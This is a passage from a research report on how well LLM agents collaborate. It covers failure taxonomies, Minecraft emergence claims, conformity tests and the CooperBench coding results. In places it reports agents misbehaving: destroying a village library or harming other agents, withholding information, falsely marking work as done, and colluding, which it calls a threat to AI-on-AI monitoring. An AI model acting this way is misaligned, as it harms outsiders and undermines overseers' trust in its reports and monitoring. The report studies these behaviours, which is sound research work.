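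These tasks are deliberately misleading, so they do not measure how often teams fail in ordinary use. GPT-4.1 also wrote 57 of the 65 tasks, and Li and colleagues kept only those that GPT-4.1 usually solved with full information and usually got wrong without it.

### How the conversations break down

Sun and colleagues had a language model describe 700 failed conversations between their paired agents, then grouped the descriptions. Four problems stood out: agents stated facts that neither view contained, did not ask their partner for missing facts, proposed an answer without combining the two views, or accepted an answer without working it out again. All four were more common in failed conversations than in successful ones, and about two-thirds of the failures had at least two.

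In one street-map puzzle, a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent swapped the rows and columns of its map and reported walls where there were none. Its partner corrected some coordinates but never questioned the walls, and the two planned their route around them. The partner could not have fixed this by reasoning more on its own, because only the first agent could see the real walls.

The best-known catalogue of such failures is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes an early version, in which expert annotators examined five open-source frameworks on 150 tasks and identified 14 kinds of failure. They used grounded theory, building categories from the records themselves instead of starting with a fixed list. Kim and colleagues cite a Cohen's kappa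 of 0.88 for agreement on the taxonomy, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The collection later grew to more than 1,600 annotated runs from seven frameworks, including AutoGen, according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026).

MAST groups failures into three broad categories. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports, from an analysis of more than 200 runs, that 41.77 percent of the observed failures were specification problems, 36.94 percent were misalignment between agents and 21.30 percent were faulty verification. These percentages don't measure how often a team fails.

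Each category also contains both software and model faults, so a fault's category doesn't determine which to repair. The following table divides the faults by likely remedy, using the short definitions in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026).

| MAST category | Software could often prevent or catch | Depends mainly on what the model says or ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | losing the conversation history; repeating finished steps | disobeying the task or the assigned role |
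| Misalignment between agents | restarting the conversation | not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against its own stated reasoning |
| Verification | stopping too early; leaving out a check | approving a wrong result |

Three of the failures in the software column (lost history, restarts and repeated steps) require the agents to share one running process. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) reports that they do not arise when each agent keeps its own context. The failures in the model column are harder to fix from outside the model, but training may help. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that its trained agents failed to use teammates' input less often.

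Some faults could be attributed to either the model or the software around it. *MASLab* (2025) ran AgentVerse on Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small model, and traced 57 percent of its errors on the MATH problems to badly formatted output. The model had trouble with the recruitment step, for example, which requires it to list a set number of experts in a fixed format. Software could detect the bad format and ask again, but a model better at following instructions might not need that check.

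Withholding information is probably the hardest failure to count from a transcript, because the transcript shows what an agent said but often not what it knew. HiddenBench avoids this problem by recording which facts each agent received. A catalogue built only from failed discussions cannot show whether the same habits are just as common in successful ones. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) has this limitation because it draws its categories from discussions that ended in a wrong answer.

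Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not remove all these failures, since a badly organised group can fail even when its members are capable. Refining the agents' roles and the orchestration was not enough either, so at least with the models of early 2025, both the software and the models needed work.

### The case for frameworks

Training requires access to a model's weights, which developers of closed models rarely give, but a framework only needs to send messages and read replies. With just this access, Sun and colleagues added four instructions to their agents' prompts, telling them to give a source for every number, ask the partner one specific question, list the combined facts before proposing an answer, and recompute the partner's answer before accepting it. Together these instructions closed 38 percent of the gap between pairs and solo agents, give or take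 14 points. The absolute gain is less certain, because the main results show an average rise of 0.079, while a separate tally over 31 tasks shows a rise of 0.037, from 0.402 to 0.439.

Developers can also remove individual rules from a framework to see which ones matter, and then revise it. When Sun and colleagues removed the instruction to recompute, the share of the gap closed on spatial puzzles fell from 27 to 2 percent. The rule about sources mattered most on relational puzzles, and the rule about asking questions mattered most on constraint puzzles. The margins of error are wide, but a developer could test such a change on their own task in an afternoon, without retraining anything.

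The same discussion rules can also help several models. The structured HiddenBench discussion that greatly improved GPT-4.1's results raised Gemini-2.5-Flash teams from 17.3 to 72.7 percent on the same 18 tasks, and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite teams from 4.3 to 74.3 percent.

Finally, a framework can enforce a step that a model might skip. In one maze, a DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent drew a combined map with a wall on one square, proposed a route through that square, and ended the conversation in the same message. An instruction to wait for the partner's check might have prevented this, but the agent could have ignored it. The framework could have kept the conversation open until the partner replied. Better still, it could have checked the answer itself, since a program can test whether a route crosses a wall.

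## What emergent collaboration does and does not show

Agents in a group sometimes help each other in ways that nobody explicitly programmed or trained, which researchers call emergent behaviour. If it were common and dependable, developers could get good collaborators without cultivating them. In AgentVerse, Chen and colleagues reported some early and often repeated examples from agents crafting items together in the video game Minecraft.

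### Helping, conforming and destroying in Minecraft

The agents made things such as paper, paintings, books and bookshelves. They agreed on a plan in conversation, and a separate model then worked out each agent's assignment from the transcript. Voyager, an existing Minecraft agent running on GPT-4, broke each assignment into steps and carried them out. The framework then reported what each agent was carrying and which steps had failed, and the agents resumed their discussion.

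Chen and colleagues describe three kinds of "volunteer" behaviour. In one episode, Alice proposed to collect sugar canes for paper while Bob waited, and Bob suggested that they both collect them. In another, Alice had the canes and Bob had the crafting table, so she offered to drop her canes for him to use. In a third, Alice and Bob had finished their own jobs and offered to help Charlie, who still needed more leather.

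Conformity, in the paper's terms, was also useful here. When Charlie drifted into crafting items the task did not need, Alice and Bob criticised this, and Charlie admitted the mistake and returned to the shared goal. But instead of gathering materials, an agent would occasionally harm other agents or destroy a village library to get what it needed.

These are selected episodes. Chen and colleagues do not report how many games they ran or how many contained each behaviour, and their only indication of frequency is the word "occasionally". They also do not compare the games with a control, such as the same task under a different prompt. A later survey by Tran and colleagues repeats the finding without mentioning these limits, describing agents in frameworks like AgentVerse as showing "emergent social behaviors such as collaboration and negotiation".

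The appendices show only part of what the agents had read. Each agent's role was "an experienced Minecraft player", and the agents spoke in a fixed order until they agreed on who would do what. Chen and colleagues print the full prompts for their benchmark and tool tasks but not for Minecraft. The tool prompt is still informative because they say the same behaviours can appear in the tool tasks. It tells agents to split up the work, consider each member's "skills, resources, and availability", and arrange for parallel execution, with "parallel" in capitals. Bob's suggestion about the sugar canes is what an agent following those instructions would propose. If the Minecraft prompt was similar, the agents were partly following instructions.

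Some of the help also came from the framework. It showed the group which of Charlie's steps had failed and then prompted everyone to plan again, so Alice and Bob, who had nothing left to do, did not have to discover that Charlie needed leather.

### Four explanations for an offer of help

Alice and Bob's offer could have come about in at least four ways, and more than one may be true.

The agents may have made these offers because the prompt urged them to coordinate. An experimenter could run the same games with a prompt that urges coordination, one that only names the item to craft, and one that tells agents to finish their own job and stop. If the offers disappear without the urging, the prompt caused them.

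The agents may have been imitating human teamwork. The text that models learn from contains many stories in which someone who finishes early offers to help, and a model could make the same offer without working out whether help would be useful. To test this, the experimenter could add a rule that makes helping harmful, such as one where a second player near the cows scares them away. An agent that has read the rule and still offers to join Charlie is probably imitating those stories.

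Agents that run on the same model may also produce matching plans because they reason alike, which can look like coordination. Researchers can test for this by blocking the agents' messages and checking whether their plans still fit together, then replacing one agent with a different developer's model. Similar reasoning would explain easy agreement better than it would explain a division of labour, since two copies of the same model might well choose the same job.

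Finally, the agents may have been responding to what Charlie needed. To test this, an experimenter could start games that are identical except that Charlie lacks leather, lacks wood or lacks nothing, and remove his inventory from the automatic report so that the others have to ask. If their offers matched what he lacked, that would be good evidence that they were responding to his needs. The model could still have learned to notice what a teammate is missing by imitating human stories, but that would hardly matter to a developer as long as the behaviour held up in new situations.

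### The case against counting anecdotes

The missing counts are typical of the field. *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa et al., 2025) examined more than 60 papers that mention emergent behaviour and found that only a few define clear metrics for it. Most describe the behaviours the researchers found most notable. In one case, researchers left a large group of agents running in Minecraft and, from what they saw, claimed milestones towards an AI civilisation.

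La Malfa and colleagues use emergence in its usual sense, to mean that a whole has properties that appear only when its parts interact. Showing this requires knowing what the parts would do alone. But in multi-agent language model systems, each part is already a powerful general-purpose model, and developers direct much of its behaviour in the group through orchestrators, workflows and prompts. A striking behaviour may therefore be something one model would produce alone, or a by-product of its instructions. Loose prompts and hallucinations also make it harder to tell whether agents are coordinating or only appear to be by chance.

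They ask for a definition that an experiment could prove wrong. They also suggest separating behaviour that relates to the agents' given objective, such as cheating on a productivity score, from the appearance of an entirely new objective. By that standard, destroying the library relates to the given objective, since the agent was still trying to get materials for its task.

La Malfa and colleagues consider the reply that emergence is surprising by nature, and that biologists and economists also study bird flocks, ant colonies and market crashes by observing them. This is a fair defence of observing before measuring, since nobody could have designed a test for volunteer behaviour without first noticing it. But a few observed episodes cannot show how often agents help or which of the four explanations is correct. Another reply is that models need no social training because a simple orchestrator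 can coordinate them. That may be true for many products, but the cooperation then comes from the orchestrator.

Riedl and Rosas (2026) later made a similar complaint and proposed a remedy in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*. They cite AgentVerse's phrase "greater-than-the-sum-of-its-parts" as an example of a claim that needs a test. They count a system's behaviour as emergent only if its parts jointly carry information about the outcome that no part carries alone. They call this synergy.

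The earlier example of the two connectors shows what synergy means. Let *X*₁ be the type ordered, *X*₂ the type delivered, and *Y* whether they match. The information that both observations carry about *Y* divides into four parts:

*I*(*X*₁, *X*₂; *Y*) = redundant + unique to *X*₁ + unique to *X*₂ + synergistic.

Neither observation is useful alone, so the one bit of information they provide together is entirely synergistic. If both agents had instead seen a label reading "correct item", that bit would have been entirely redundant. Riedl and Rosas conclude that perfectly synchronised or cloned parts can supply only redundant information.

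### A guessing game without messages

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) had already applied this idea in a controlled experiment. Every round, ten agents each choose a whole number from 0 to 50, and their numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate, do not know how many others are playing, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

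Suppose the target is 237 and each of ten agents repeatedly guesses the midpoint of the range it thinks is left. The agents all say 25, for a total of 250, which is too high. They then say 12, 18, 21 and 23, all too low, followed by 24, which gives 240 and is too high. They are stuck between 230 and 240. To hit 237, seven agents have to say 24 while three say 23, so they must stop behaving alike.

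Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three prompts. The first explained the game and recommended the midpoint strategy. The second also gave each agent a persona, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The third kept the personas and told agents to think about what the others might guess.

One of Riedl's measures compares the group with its members. Let *V*ₜ be the group's error in round *t*, meaning its total minus the target, and let *X*ₖ,ₜ be the guess of agent *k*, measured from an equal share of the target. The score is

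*S* = *I*(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σₖ *I*(*X*ₖ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁).

The first measure is positive when the group's current error predicts its next error better than the individual guesses do when their separate predictions are added up. The second tests for synergy within pairs of agents. Riedl compared both scores with those from shuffled versions of the same data to screen out patterns that arise by chance.

Taken together, the groups showed synergy on both measures under all three prompts. But only about 3.5 percent of individual groups passed the first test at the 0.05 level, no more than expected by chance. The method may detect a tendency across hundreds of groups, but a developer could not use this test to determine whether a particular group is working as a team.

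Prompting agents with personas to also consider the other agents increased differentiation, meaning stable differences in how individual agents guessed, and alignment with the group's result. But only 18 percent of groups passed the pair measure of synergy under this prompt, compared with 37 percent under the plain prompt and 44 percent with personas alone. The guesses of three agents together helped predict the group's next error under this prompt, but had almost no predictive value under the other two. Because a third agent's guess added little to the best pair, Riedl attributes the change to agents aligning in pairs and not to more complex cooperation.

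The prompt had asked for much of this, telling agents to consider whether others were guessing higher or lower and to "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group". The agents still had to do this without seeing each other's guesses, but the experiment is better evidence that a prompt can steer a group than that agents cooperate without being told to.

GPT-4.1's success rate did not differ significantly between the three prompts, so the steering did not clearly help it. Riedl also tested four other models, running 100 groups per prompt with each, and found the following success rates.

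| Model | Plain (%) | Personas (%) | Personas, considering others (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 14 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53 | 59 | 61 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60 | 75 | 71 |
| Qwen3 235B | 51 | 71 | 58 |

Personas raised the success rate of all four models, but adding the instruction to consider others lowered it for three of them. Qwen3 agents had particular trouble reasoning about other agents they could not see. An agent might note that 8 had been too low and 9 too high, conclude that no whole number was left, and reread the instructions repeatedly, failing to account for the other agents having changed their guesses. Riedl reduced the problem by telling Qwen3 to repeat its last guess if it reconsidered more than once.

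Other checks gave mixed results. In one, Riedl sorted guesses into three levels instead of two and compared the groups with simulated agents that only followed the midpoint strategy. Only the groups told to consider others still showed pairwise synergy. Yet these groups failed an easier version of the test that the other groups passed. Riedl attributes this to sparse data, but a result that reverses when the comparison changes needs to be confirmed on another task. The link to performance is also tentative. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, though groups with more of both did better.

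The plain groups had plenty of synergy but little alignment with the goal, so synergy alone does not make a group helpful. Riedl notes that such structure also arises in very simple systems and does not imply sophisticated thinking. The measure addresses part of La Malfa and colleagues' criticism by giving emergence a testable definition, but identifying what causes it still requires experiments that change the prompt, the partner or the partner's needs.

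### Conformity that corrects and conformity that misleads

Conformity helps or hurts a team depending on whether the other agents are right. In Minecraft, the team benefited when an agent named Charlie gave in to criticism. In AgentVerse's mathematics tests, GPT-3.5 agents sometimes gave in to criticism when their answers were correct, which caused about 10 percent of their errors.

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, measured both effects with BenchForm, a benchmark of 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. The tested model answers each question alone, then again after six other agents whose answers the experimenters have fixed to be all correct or all wrong. The design follows Solomon Asch's experiments on conformity in people.

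For questions the model got wrong alone, the middle column of the next table shows how often it switched to the right answer after its peers answered correctly. For questions it got right alone, the last column shows how often it switched to a wrong answer after its peers answered incorrectly.

| Model | Corrected by right peers (%) | Misled by wrong peers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 98.7 | 95.3 |
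| Qwen2-72B | 56.1 | 28.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35.9 | 14.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.0 | 9.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 29.0 | 10.0 |

A model that collaborates well would score high in the middle column and low in the last. Qwen2-7B followed the group almost regardless of the group's answer. Llama 3.1 70B was hard to mislead but also gained little from correct peers. For Qwen2-72B, correct peers raised accuracy by 16.1 percentage points and wrong peers lowered it by 17.5, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. Training such a model to ignore its peers would remove the benefit along with the harm.

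An agent could do better by learning whose answers to trust, but the models used past experience badly. In one version of the test, the peers answered correctly for several rounds and then all gave the same wrong answer. In that final round, GPT-4o missed 37.9 percent of the questions it could answer alone, compared with 24.4 percent when it had no history with the group. In the opposite version, the peers were wrong at first and right at the end. Llama 3 70B then missed 69.9 percent of the questions it had answered correctly alone, although six agents had just given the right answer. Weng and colleagues include these errors in their conformity rate, but they look more like distrust strong enough to make a model abandon its own answer.

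Chen and colleagues did not see GPT-4 abandon correct answers in their mathematics test, while BenchForm found that the later GPT-4o often did. The settings differ a good deal. In AgentVerse's mathematics groups, two agents discussed a solution, whereas BenchForm puts one model against six that all agree. Larger models also tended to be more independent. The share of questions that Qwen2 answered correctly both alone and in the two tests with a history rose from 19.6 percent for the 7B model to 57.6 percent for the 72B one. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about models from late 2026.

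### When agents cooperate against people's interests

An agent could read its partners' needs perfectly, weigh their advice well and still do harm. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that share a goal, as when HiddenBench teams do not share the decisive facts. Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, for instance between competitors in a market.

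Two shops' pricing agents could collude by doing everything this report has counted as good collaboration. They could tell each other their costs, ask for missing facts, check each other's sums and keep to a joint plan, and customers would pay more. The agents would get full marks on a test that scored only how well they worked together.

Hammond and colleagues point out that agents aligned with different people can still conflict when those people's interests diverge. They also warn that a group may develop dangerous capabilities or goals that no single member has, so testing each model alone could miss them. *MAEBE* (2025) attempts to address this with a framework for comparing the safety and alignment of models in isolation and in groups.

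Tearing down the village library is a small example of harm to outsiders. It may help a team make a bookshelf sooner, and an evaluator who scores only the finished bookshelf would reward the team for it. To detect the harm, the evaluator would have to record what happened to everyone the agents affected, including villagers outside the team.

Some safety methods depend on agents refusing to cooperate with each other. Hammond and colleagues observe that a growing number of proposals for safer AI involve several AI systems, and they list collusion as a threat to schemes that set one system against another. A model that monitors another agent for misconduct has to report what it finds, even when keeping quiet would be more cooperative.

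## Measuring collaborative ability apart from the framework

To test whether a model can collaborate by itself, researchers have to let the agents decide what to say, what to ask for and when to help. Three recent experiments do this with mazes, shared code and scattered office information. Each still has some framework, because it has rules and a prompt, and some of the behaviour that the researchers attribute to the models comes from the prompt.

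### Mazes without a shared notation

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 6×6 mazes drawn in text characters. Two agents each received a copy of the maze with about half the cells hidden, and the two copies together showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on each move before making it, could make only one move at a time, and had a set phrase to announce that they had finished. Otherwise they could describe the maze however they liked, for up to 50 turns.

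A program cannot easily score such free conversation, so GPT-4.1 read each transcript and extracted the moves the agents had agreed on. The researchers checked these moves against the maze under many possible coordinate systems and accepted the most favourable reading. If *a* is the length of the shortest route and *b* is the distance left to the goal from the last valid position, the score is

(*a* − *b*) / *a*.

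A pair that stops two steps short of the goal in an eight-step maze scores 0.75, and one that ends further from the goal than it started scores below zero.

Each model also worked alone, once with the complete maze and once with both half-hidden copies. The version with two copies is the fairer baseline for the pairs. About a third of the models did significantly worse with two copies than with one complete maze. Nearly all the models did worse in pairs, with each agent holding one copy, than alone. Davidson and colleagues checked whether the pairs ran out of turns or context and concluded that this was unlikely to explain the drop.

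An exchange between two Grok 3 agents shows how easily a pair can misunderstand each other. The first agent gave each cell as (row, column) without saying so, and the second used (column, row). Neither noticed the mismatch, because the start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) look the same in either order. The first agent could see that the cell to the right of the start was open, and only the second could see that the cell below the start was a wall. The second agent reported this wall as (1,2), which the first agent read as the open cell on the right. The first agent had also wrongly described the hidden cell below the start as open. It then gave up its correct observation about the cell on the right, apologised, and agreed that moving down looked safe.

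A developer could prevent this mistake with one line in the prompt that specifies the order of the coordinates. Davidson and colleagues left out such guidance on purpose, because agents from different companies will often have to work together without an agreed format.

Some models supply the format themselves. OpenAI's o3 opened one dialogue by stating that row 0, column 0 was the top left corner, listing every cell it could see, and asking about two hidden cells next to the start. GPT-4.1 mini opened by explaining what its symbols meant and suggesting that the agents describe their surroundings. Both models can solve these mazes alone, but pairs of o3 averaged 0.88 and pairs of GPT-4.1 mini only 0.39. In a larger sample of transcripts, pairs that established common references also scored higher, even after the researchers controlled for model family and route length.

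The losses were especially large in models that Davidson and colleagues describe as distilled, meaning trained to imitate a larger model. GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored far below GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers suggest that distillation may lose more than rare knowledge. They point to Grok 3 mini, which xAI reportedly built as a small model without distillation, and which outscored the larger Grok 3. But distilled models are also small, and companies publish little about how they train them. Separating the effects of size and distillation would require training models of the same size with and without distillation.

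### Letting a stronger model open the dialogue

When different models worked together, the order in which they spoke affected their scores. o3 and GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.77 when o3 went first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. Imitation probably explains some of this difference. In one dialogue, GPT-4.1 mini began by proposing a step to the right, and o3 followed its example by planning one step at a time. o3 still named a coordinate system, but it never described its whole map.

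The partner can also greatly affect a model's score. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 0.48 with a copy of itself and 0.90 when Grok 3 mini opened the conversation, so a single score for Sonnet 4 as a collaborator would mean little. Grok 3 mini was good at challenging mistakes. When Gemini 2.5 Flash misread its own map and reported a wall, Grok 3 mini pointed out that Gemini had earlier described that cell as open, and Gemini corrected itself.

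Davidson and colleagues based a method they call relay inference on the effect of speaking order. A strong model takes one side of the conversation for the first few turns, and a weaker model then replaces it. They intended the method for a company whose agent must work with another company's agent and that wants to pay for an expensive model as briefly as possible. They tested handovers after two, four, six and eight turns, with at least 100 dialogues for each.

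A single opening message from o3 substantially raised the scores of two weak models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The message mainly defined the coordinates, and it could not have revealed the route because o3 had seen only its own half of the maze. The weak models could evidently use a shared notation that they had failed to set up themselves, so a good part of their difficulty was in starting the collaboration. The researchers also let two weak models begin and brought in o3 later, which helped less the longer the weak models had been talking.

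Relay inference is a change to the framework, and a fixed rule about coordinates might work as well in mazes and cost less to run. But a strong opening model can work out what the agents need to agree on when the developer does not know in advance.

### Two features in one codebase

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) tests whether pairs of coding agents can add two features to the same software. The researchers wrote 199 small features for 12 open-source libraries and combined them into 652 tasks, in which each agent adds one feature. They also wrote code that implements both features in each task, which shows that the features are compatible. But in 77.3 percent of tasks the reference solutions for the two features conflict, so the agents have to coordinate.

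Each agent works on its own copy of the code and cannot see its partner's assignment or edits. It can take up to 100 actions, including sending messages at any time. At the end, git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, merges the two sets of changes. The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features. In the solo version, one agent implements both features.

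| Model | Solo successes (of 652) | Pair successes (of 652) | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 | 183 | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 | 168 | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 | 91 | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 | 87 | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 | 30 | 27% |

Khatua and colleagues describe the size of this loss somewhat inconsistently. They say that pairs of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25 percent of the time, about half the solo rate. The counts give 28 and 26 percent for pairs, compared with 48 and 47 percent alone. The *CooperBench* abstract reports success rates "on average 30% lower" for agents working together, and its conference version also gives a 30 percent average drop.

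Averaging over all five models, including weak ones with few solo successes to lose, does not explain the abstract's 30 percent figure. Together, the models lost 46 percent of their solo successes, and their individual loss rates average 43 percent. The average drop is only 15 percentage points. The counts are safer to cite than the abstract.

Another estimate, adjusted for task difficulty, is that pairs lose 41 percent of solo performance. Khatua and colleagues ranked tasks by how many models failed them alone, then plotted solo and paired success rates against difficulty. The area under the curve was 0.338 for solo work and 0.200 for pairs. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes the senior author, Diyi Yang, as saying that the best coding agents lose "nearly half their capability" when they share work, which matches the counts for GPT-5 and Claude.

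The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. The researchers suggest that agents have spare attention for coordination on easy tasks but lose it as the coding gets harder. The gap was smaller on the hardest tasks because few models could solve them even alone.

A small trial on 46 tasks also found that the success rate fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30 percent with four. A larger group has to combine more sets of changes, so the decline does not show that each agent cooperated less well.

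### Why messages prevented conflicts but not failures

When Khatua and colleagues switched off messaging, the success rate hardly changed. GPT-5 pairs completed 27.9 percent of tasks with or without messages, while Claude pairs completed 27.3 percent without them and 25.9 percent with them. Messages did clearly reduce merge conflicts, in which git finds incompatible changes to the same lines.

This is partly because the evaluation repaired many of these conflicts anyway. It first tried an ordinary git merge. If the merged code did not pass, it tried keeping both agents' lines, then used a small model trained to resolve trivial conflicts. With the ordinary merge alone, messaging raised GPT-5's result from 13.9 to 20.4 percent and Claude's from 12.3 to 16.7 percent. The later repairs removed this advantage. Messages might be quite useful to a team without such repair tools.

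The messages were also mostly about where to edit and seldom about what the code should do. In one task, two agents worked on Jinja, a Python library for generating text from templates. They were extending a function that groups items by a shared attribute. One agent had to add an option, off by default, to treat "CA" and "ca" as different groups. The other had to add an option to reverse the order of the groups. The agents exchanged ten messages, mainly about line numbers and who would edit which part. The second agent reported the first agent's option as on by default, and the first agent never corrected the mistake. Neither checked what the other had written, and the task failed.

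Khatua and colleagues distinguish spatial coordination, which is agreement on locations, from semantic coordination, which is agreement on behaviour. Their prompt strongly favoured spatial coordination. It told agents that they "must prevent any merge conflicts" and should specify exact file paths and line numbers, but it did not ask them to confirm default values or describe how their features should behave together. They say that refining the prompt brought only marginal gains, but the refinements they describe were aimed mostly at merge conflicts, so a prompt that also covers behaviour would be worth testing.

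Agents often ignored what their partners told them. In one case, an agent warned its partner that copying its work into both branches would cause a conflict. The partner copied it anyway, with a mistake in the text pattern, and the merged code kept the faulty version. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs closely and attributed 42 percent to agents acting as if a partner's clearly stated work did not exist, 32 percent to broken or uncheckable commitments, and 26 percent to poor communication, such as unanswered questions.

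The framework made some of these commitments impossible to verify. An agent in an isolated workspace cannot inspect its partner's code, so it has to take a claim of completion on trust. In one run, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later marked the job as done, but the check was missing from the merged code. Sending the lines of code themselves would have given the partner something to verify.

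Successful pairs sometimes coordinated better in three ways. They divided roles, and both agents explicitly confirmed who would do what. They divided resources, usually by assigning each agent certain files or line ranges. And they negotiated, for example when one agent set out two complete plans and the other chose between them. Khatua and colleagues describe these behaviours as rare, emergent and unprompted. But the prompt told agents to divide a shared file into "non-overlapping sections with specific line ranges", so at least the pairs that divided resources were following an instruction. The other two behaviours are more plausibly emergent.

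### Later runs of the coding tasks

Later runs used newer models and let agents share code. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results that the CooperBench project released for GPT-5.5 on all 652 tasks. One agent succeeded on 362, two equal partners who could exchange code through git succeeded on 329, and a team with a lead agent succeeded on 403. The equal partners succeeded on 9 percent fewer tasks than the single agent, compared with 42 percent fewer for GPT-5 in the original experiment. Both the model and the software had changed, so the smaller drop does not show that GPT-5.5 is a better collaborator.

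CooperBench (2026), the project's report on the full dataset, found that when agents shared code, both produced identical patches in 32 percent of cases. They had copied each other's changes until both had a solution to the same feature and the other feature was lost. Teams with a lead avoided this, but most of their remaining failures happened because the lead combined the work badly.

The team's advantage over a single agent also varies between reports. The project's *CooperAgents* (2026) report gives earlier results of 48 percent for a single agent and 62 percent for a team, both using OpenAI's Codex software. On a subset of 50 tasks, another project report, *CooperBench* (2026), found that the team led by only two points, which is within the noise.

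A cleaner comparison uses Claude Opus 4.6, which is newer than any model in the original experiment. A single agent succeeded on 26 of 47 tasks, while two agents working as equal partners succeeded on 13. Du and colleagues then ran pairs of Opus 4.6 agents in Relic, a framework that turns recurring problems into rules that software enforces, for example by requiring a review before a merge. These pairs succeeded on 28 tasks. Their lead over the single agent is too small to mean much, but the improvement from 13 to 28 is large, and it required no change to the model's weights.

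Du and colleagues also found faults in 183 of the 652 tasks. In one, a setting was `compress` in the description but `compression` in the hidden tests. In another, the description specified two file formats but the tests required a third. Without the faulty tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 66.3 percent of the time alone, 59.1 percent as equal partners and 74.4 percent with a lead, so the order stayed the same. The audit ran alongside trials of their own system, Relic, which had failed or received no verdict on 162 of the 183 tasks. This makes Relic's headline score, 79.1 percent after the exclusions, less certain than the order of the other three scores.

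The newest models in these reruns are GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, both older than the leading models of late 2026. A rerun with the leading models should include the original condition, in which agents have separate workspaces and can only exchange messages. Without that condition, a smaller gap could be due to the shared code rather than the models' ability to collaborate.

### Separating unwillingness from inability

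A pair can fail in the coding tasks because one agent does not understand what its partner needs, or because it understands but does not provide it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) uses a simpler setting to separate these two causes. Willingness here means only that an agent helps when it can, and the term does not describe what a model wants or feels. Competence means that an agent can ask for what it needs and finish its own tasks.

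Ten agents running on the same model play for 20 rounds. There are 100 pieces of information, such as departmental budgets, and each agent starts with different ones. Each agent always has two tasks, each requiring four pieces, and a public directory lists who holds each piece. Agents can send any number of requests and replies without penalty, and the sender keeps a copy of whatever it shares. Each agent's prompt includes instructions to "maximize the system's overall revenue" and to cooperate.

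Let *R*ᵢ be the revenue from the tasks agent *i* submits. Sharing a piece leaves the sender's *R*ᵢ unchanged but can raise the group's total, *W* = Σᵢ *R*ᵢ. An agent that follows its instructions should therefore always share, while a purely selfish agent would have no reason to share or to refuse.

The best policy is to request every missing piece, answer every request and submit each task as soon as it is ready. Requests from one round lead to a finished task in the next, so each agent can finish two tasks every two rounds. This gives 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. A program following the policy averaged 204 because pieces spread among the agents as the game went on. The researchers used 204 as the ceiling.

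Yadav and colleagues then automated each half of the exchange in turn. In one version, software sends all the necessary requests and the model decides whether to answer them, so a low score points to a failure to share. In the other, software answers every request truthfully and the model only has to ask and submit, so a low score points to a lack of competence.

At baseline, OpenAI's o3 agents completed 34.4 tasks, or 16.9 percent of the ceiling. Automating requests left them at 15.2 percent, so a lack of requests was not holding them back. Automating replies raised them to 94.9 percent, which shows that the agents could ask for information and complete tasks when they did not depend on each other to share it.

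o3 answered about 60 percent of requests, which may sound fairly cooperative. But a task can need four pieces from other agents. If each request independently had a 60 percent chance of an answer, all four pieces would arrive only 0.6⁴, or about 13 percent, of the time. Agents can repeat their requests, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows how partial withholding can stop most of a team's work.

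The table gives the average results for all eight models as percentages of the ceiling. The last two columns show the framework changes the researchers tried next.

| Model | Baseline | Requests automated | Replies automated | Explicit protocol | Sharing bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 | 80.8 | 79.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 68.5 | 61.7 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 | 63.1 | 60.3 |
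| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 | 81.6 | 67.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 | 76.9 | 67.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 | 36.8 | 33.4 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 | 30.8 | 49.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 | 9.5 | 7.0 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash showed almost the reverse pattern to o3. It did well when software made the requests and badly when it had to make them itself, so it fulfilled requests but was poor at making them.

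### How far the automation test can be trusted

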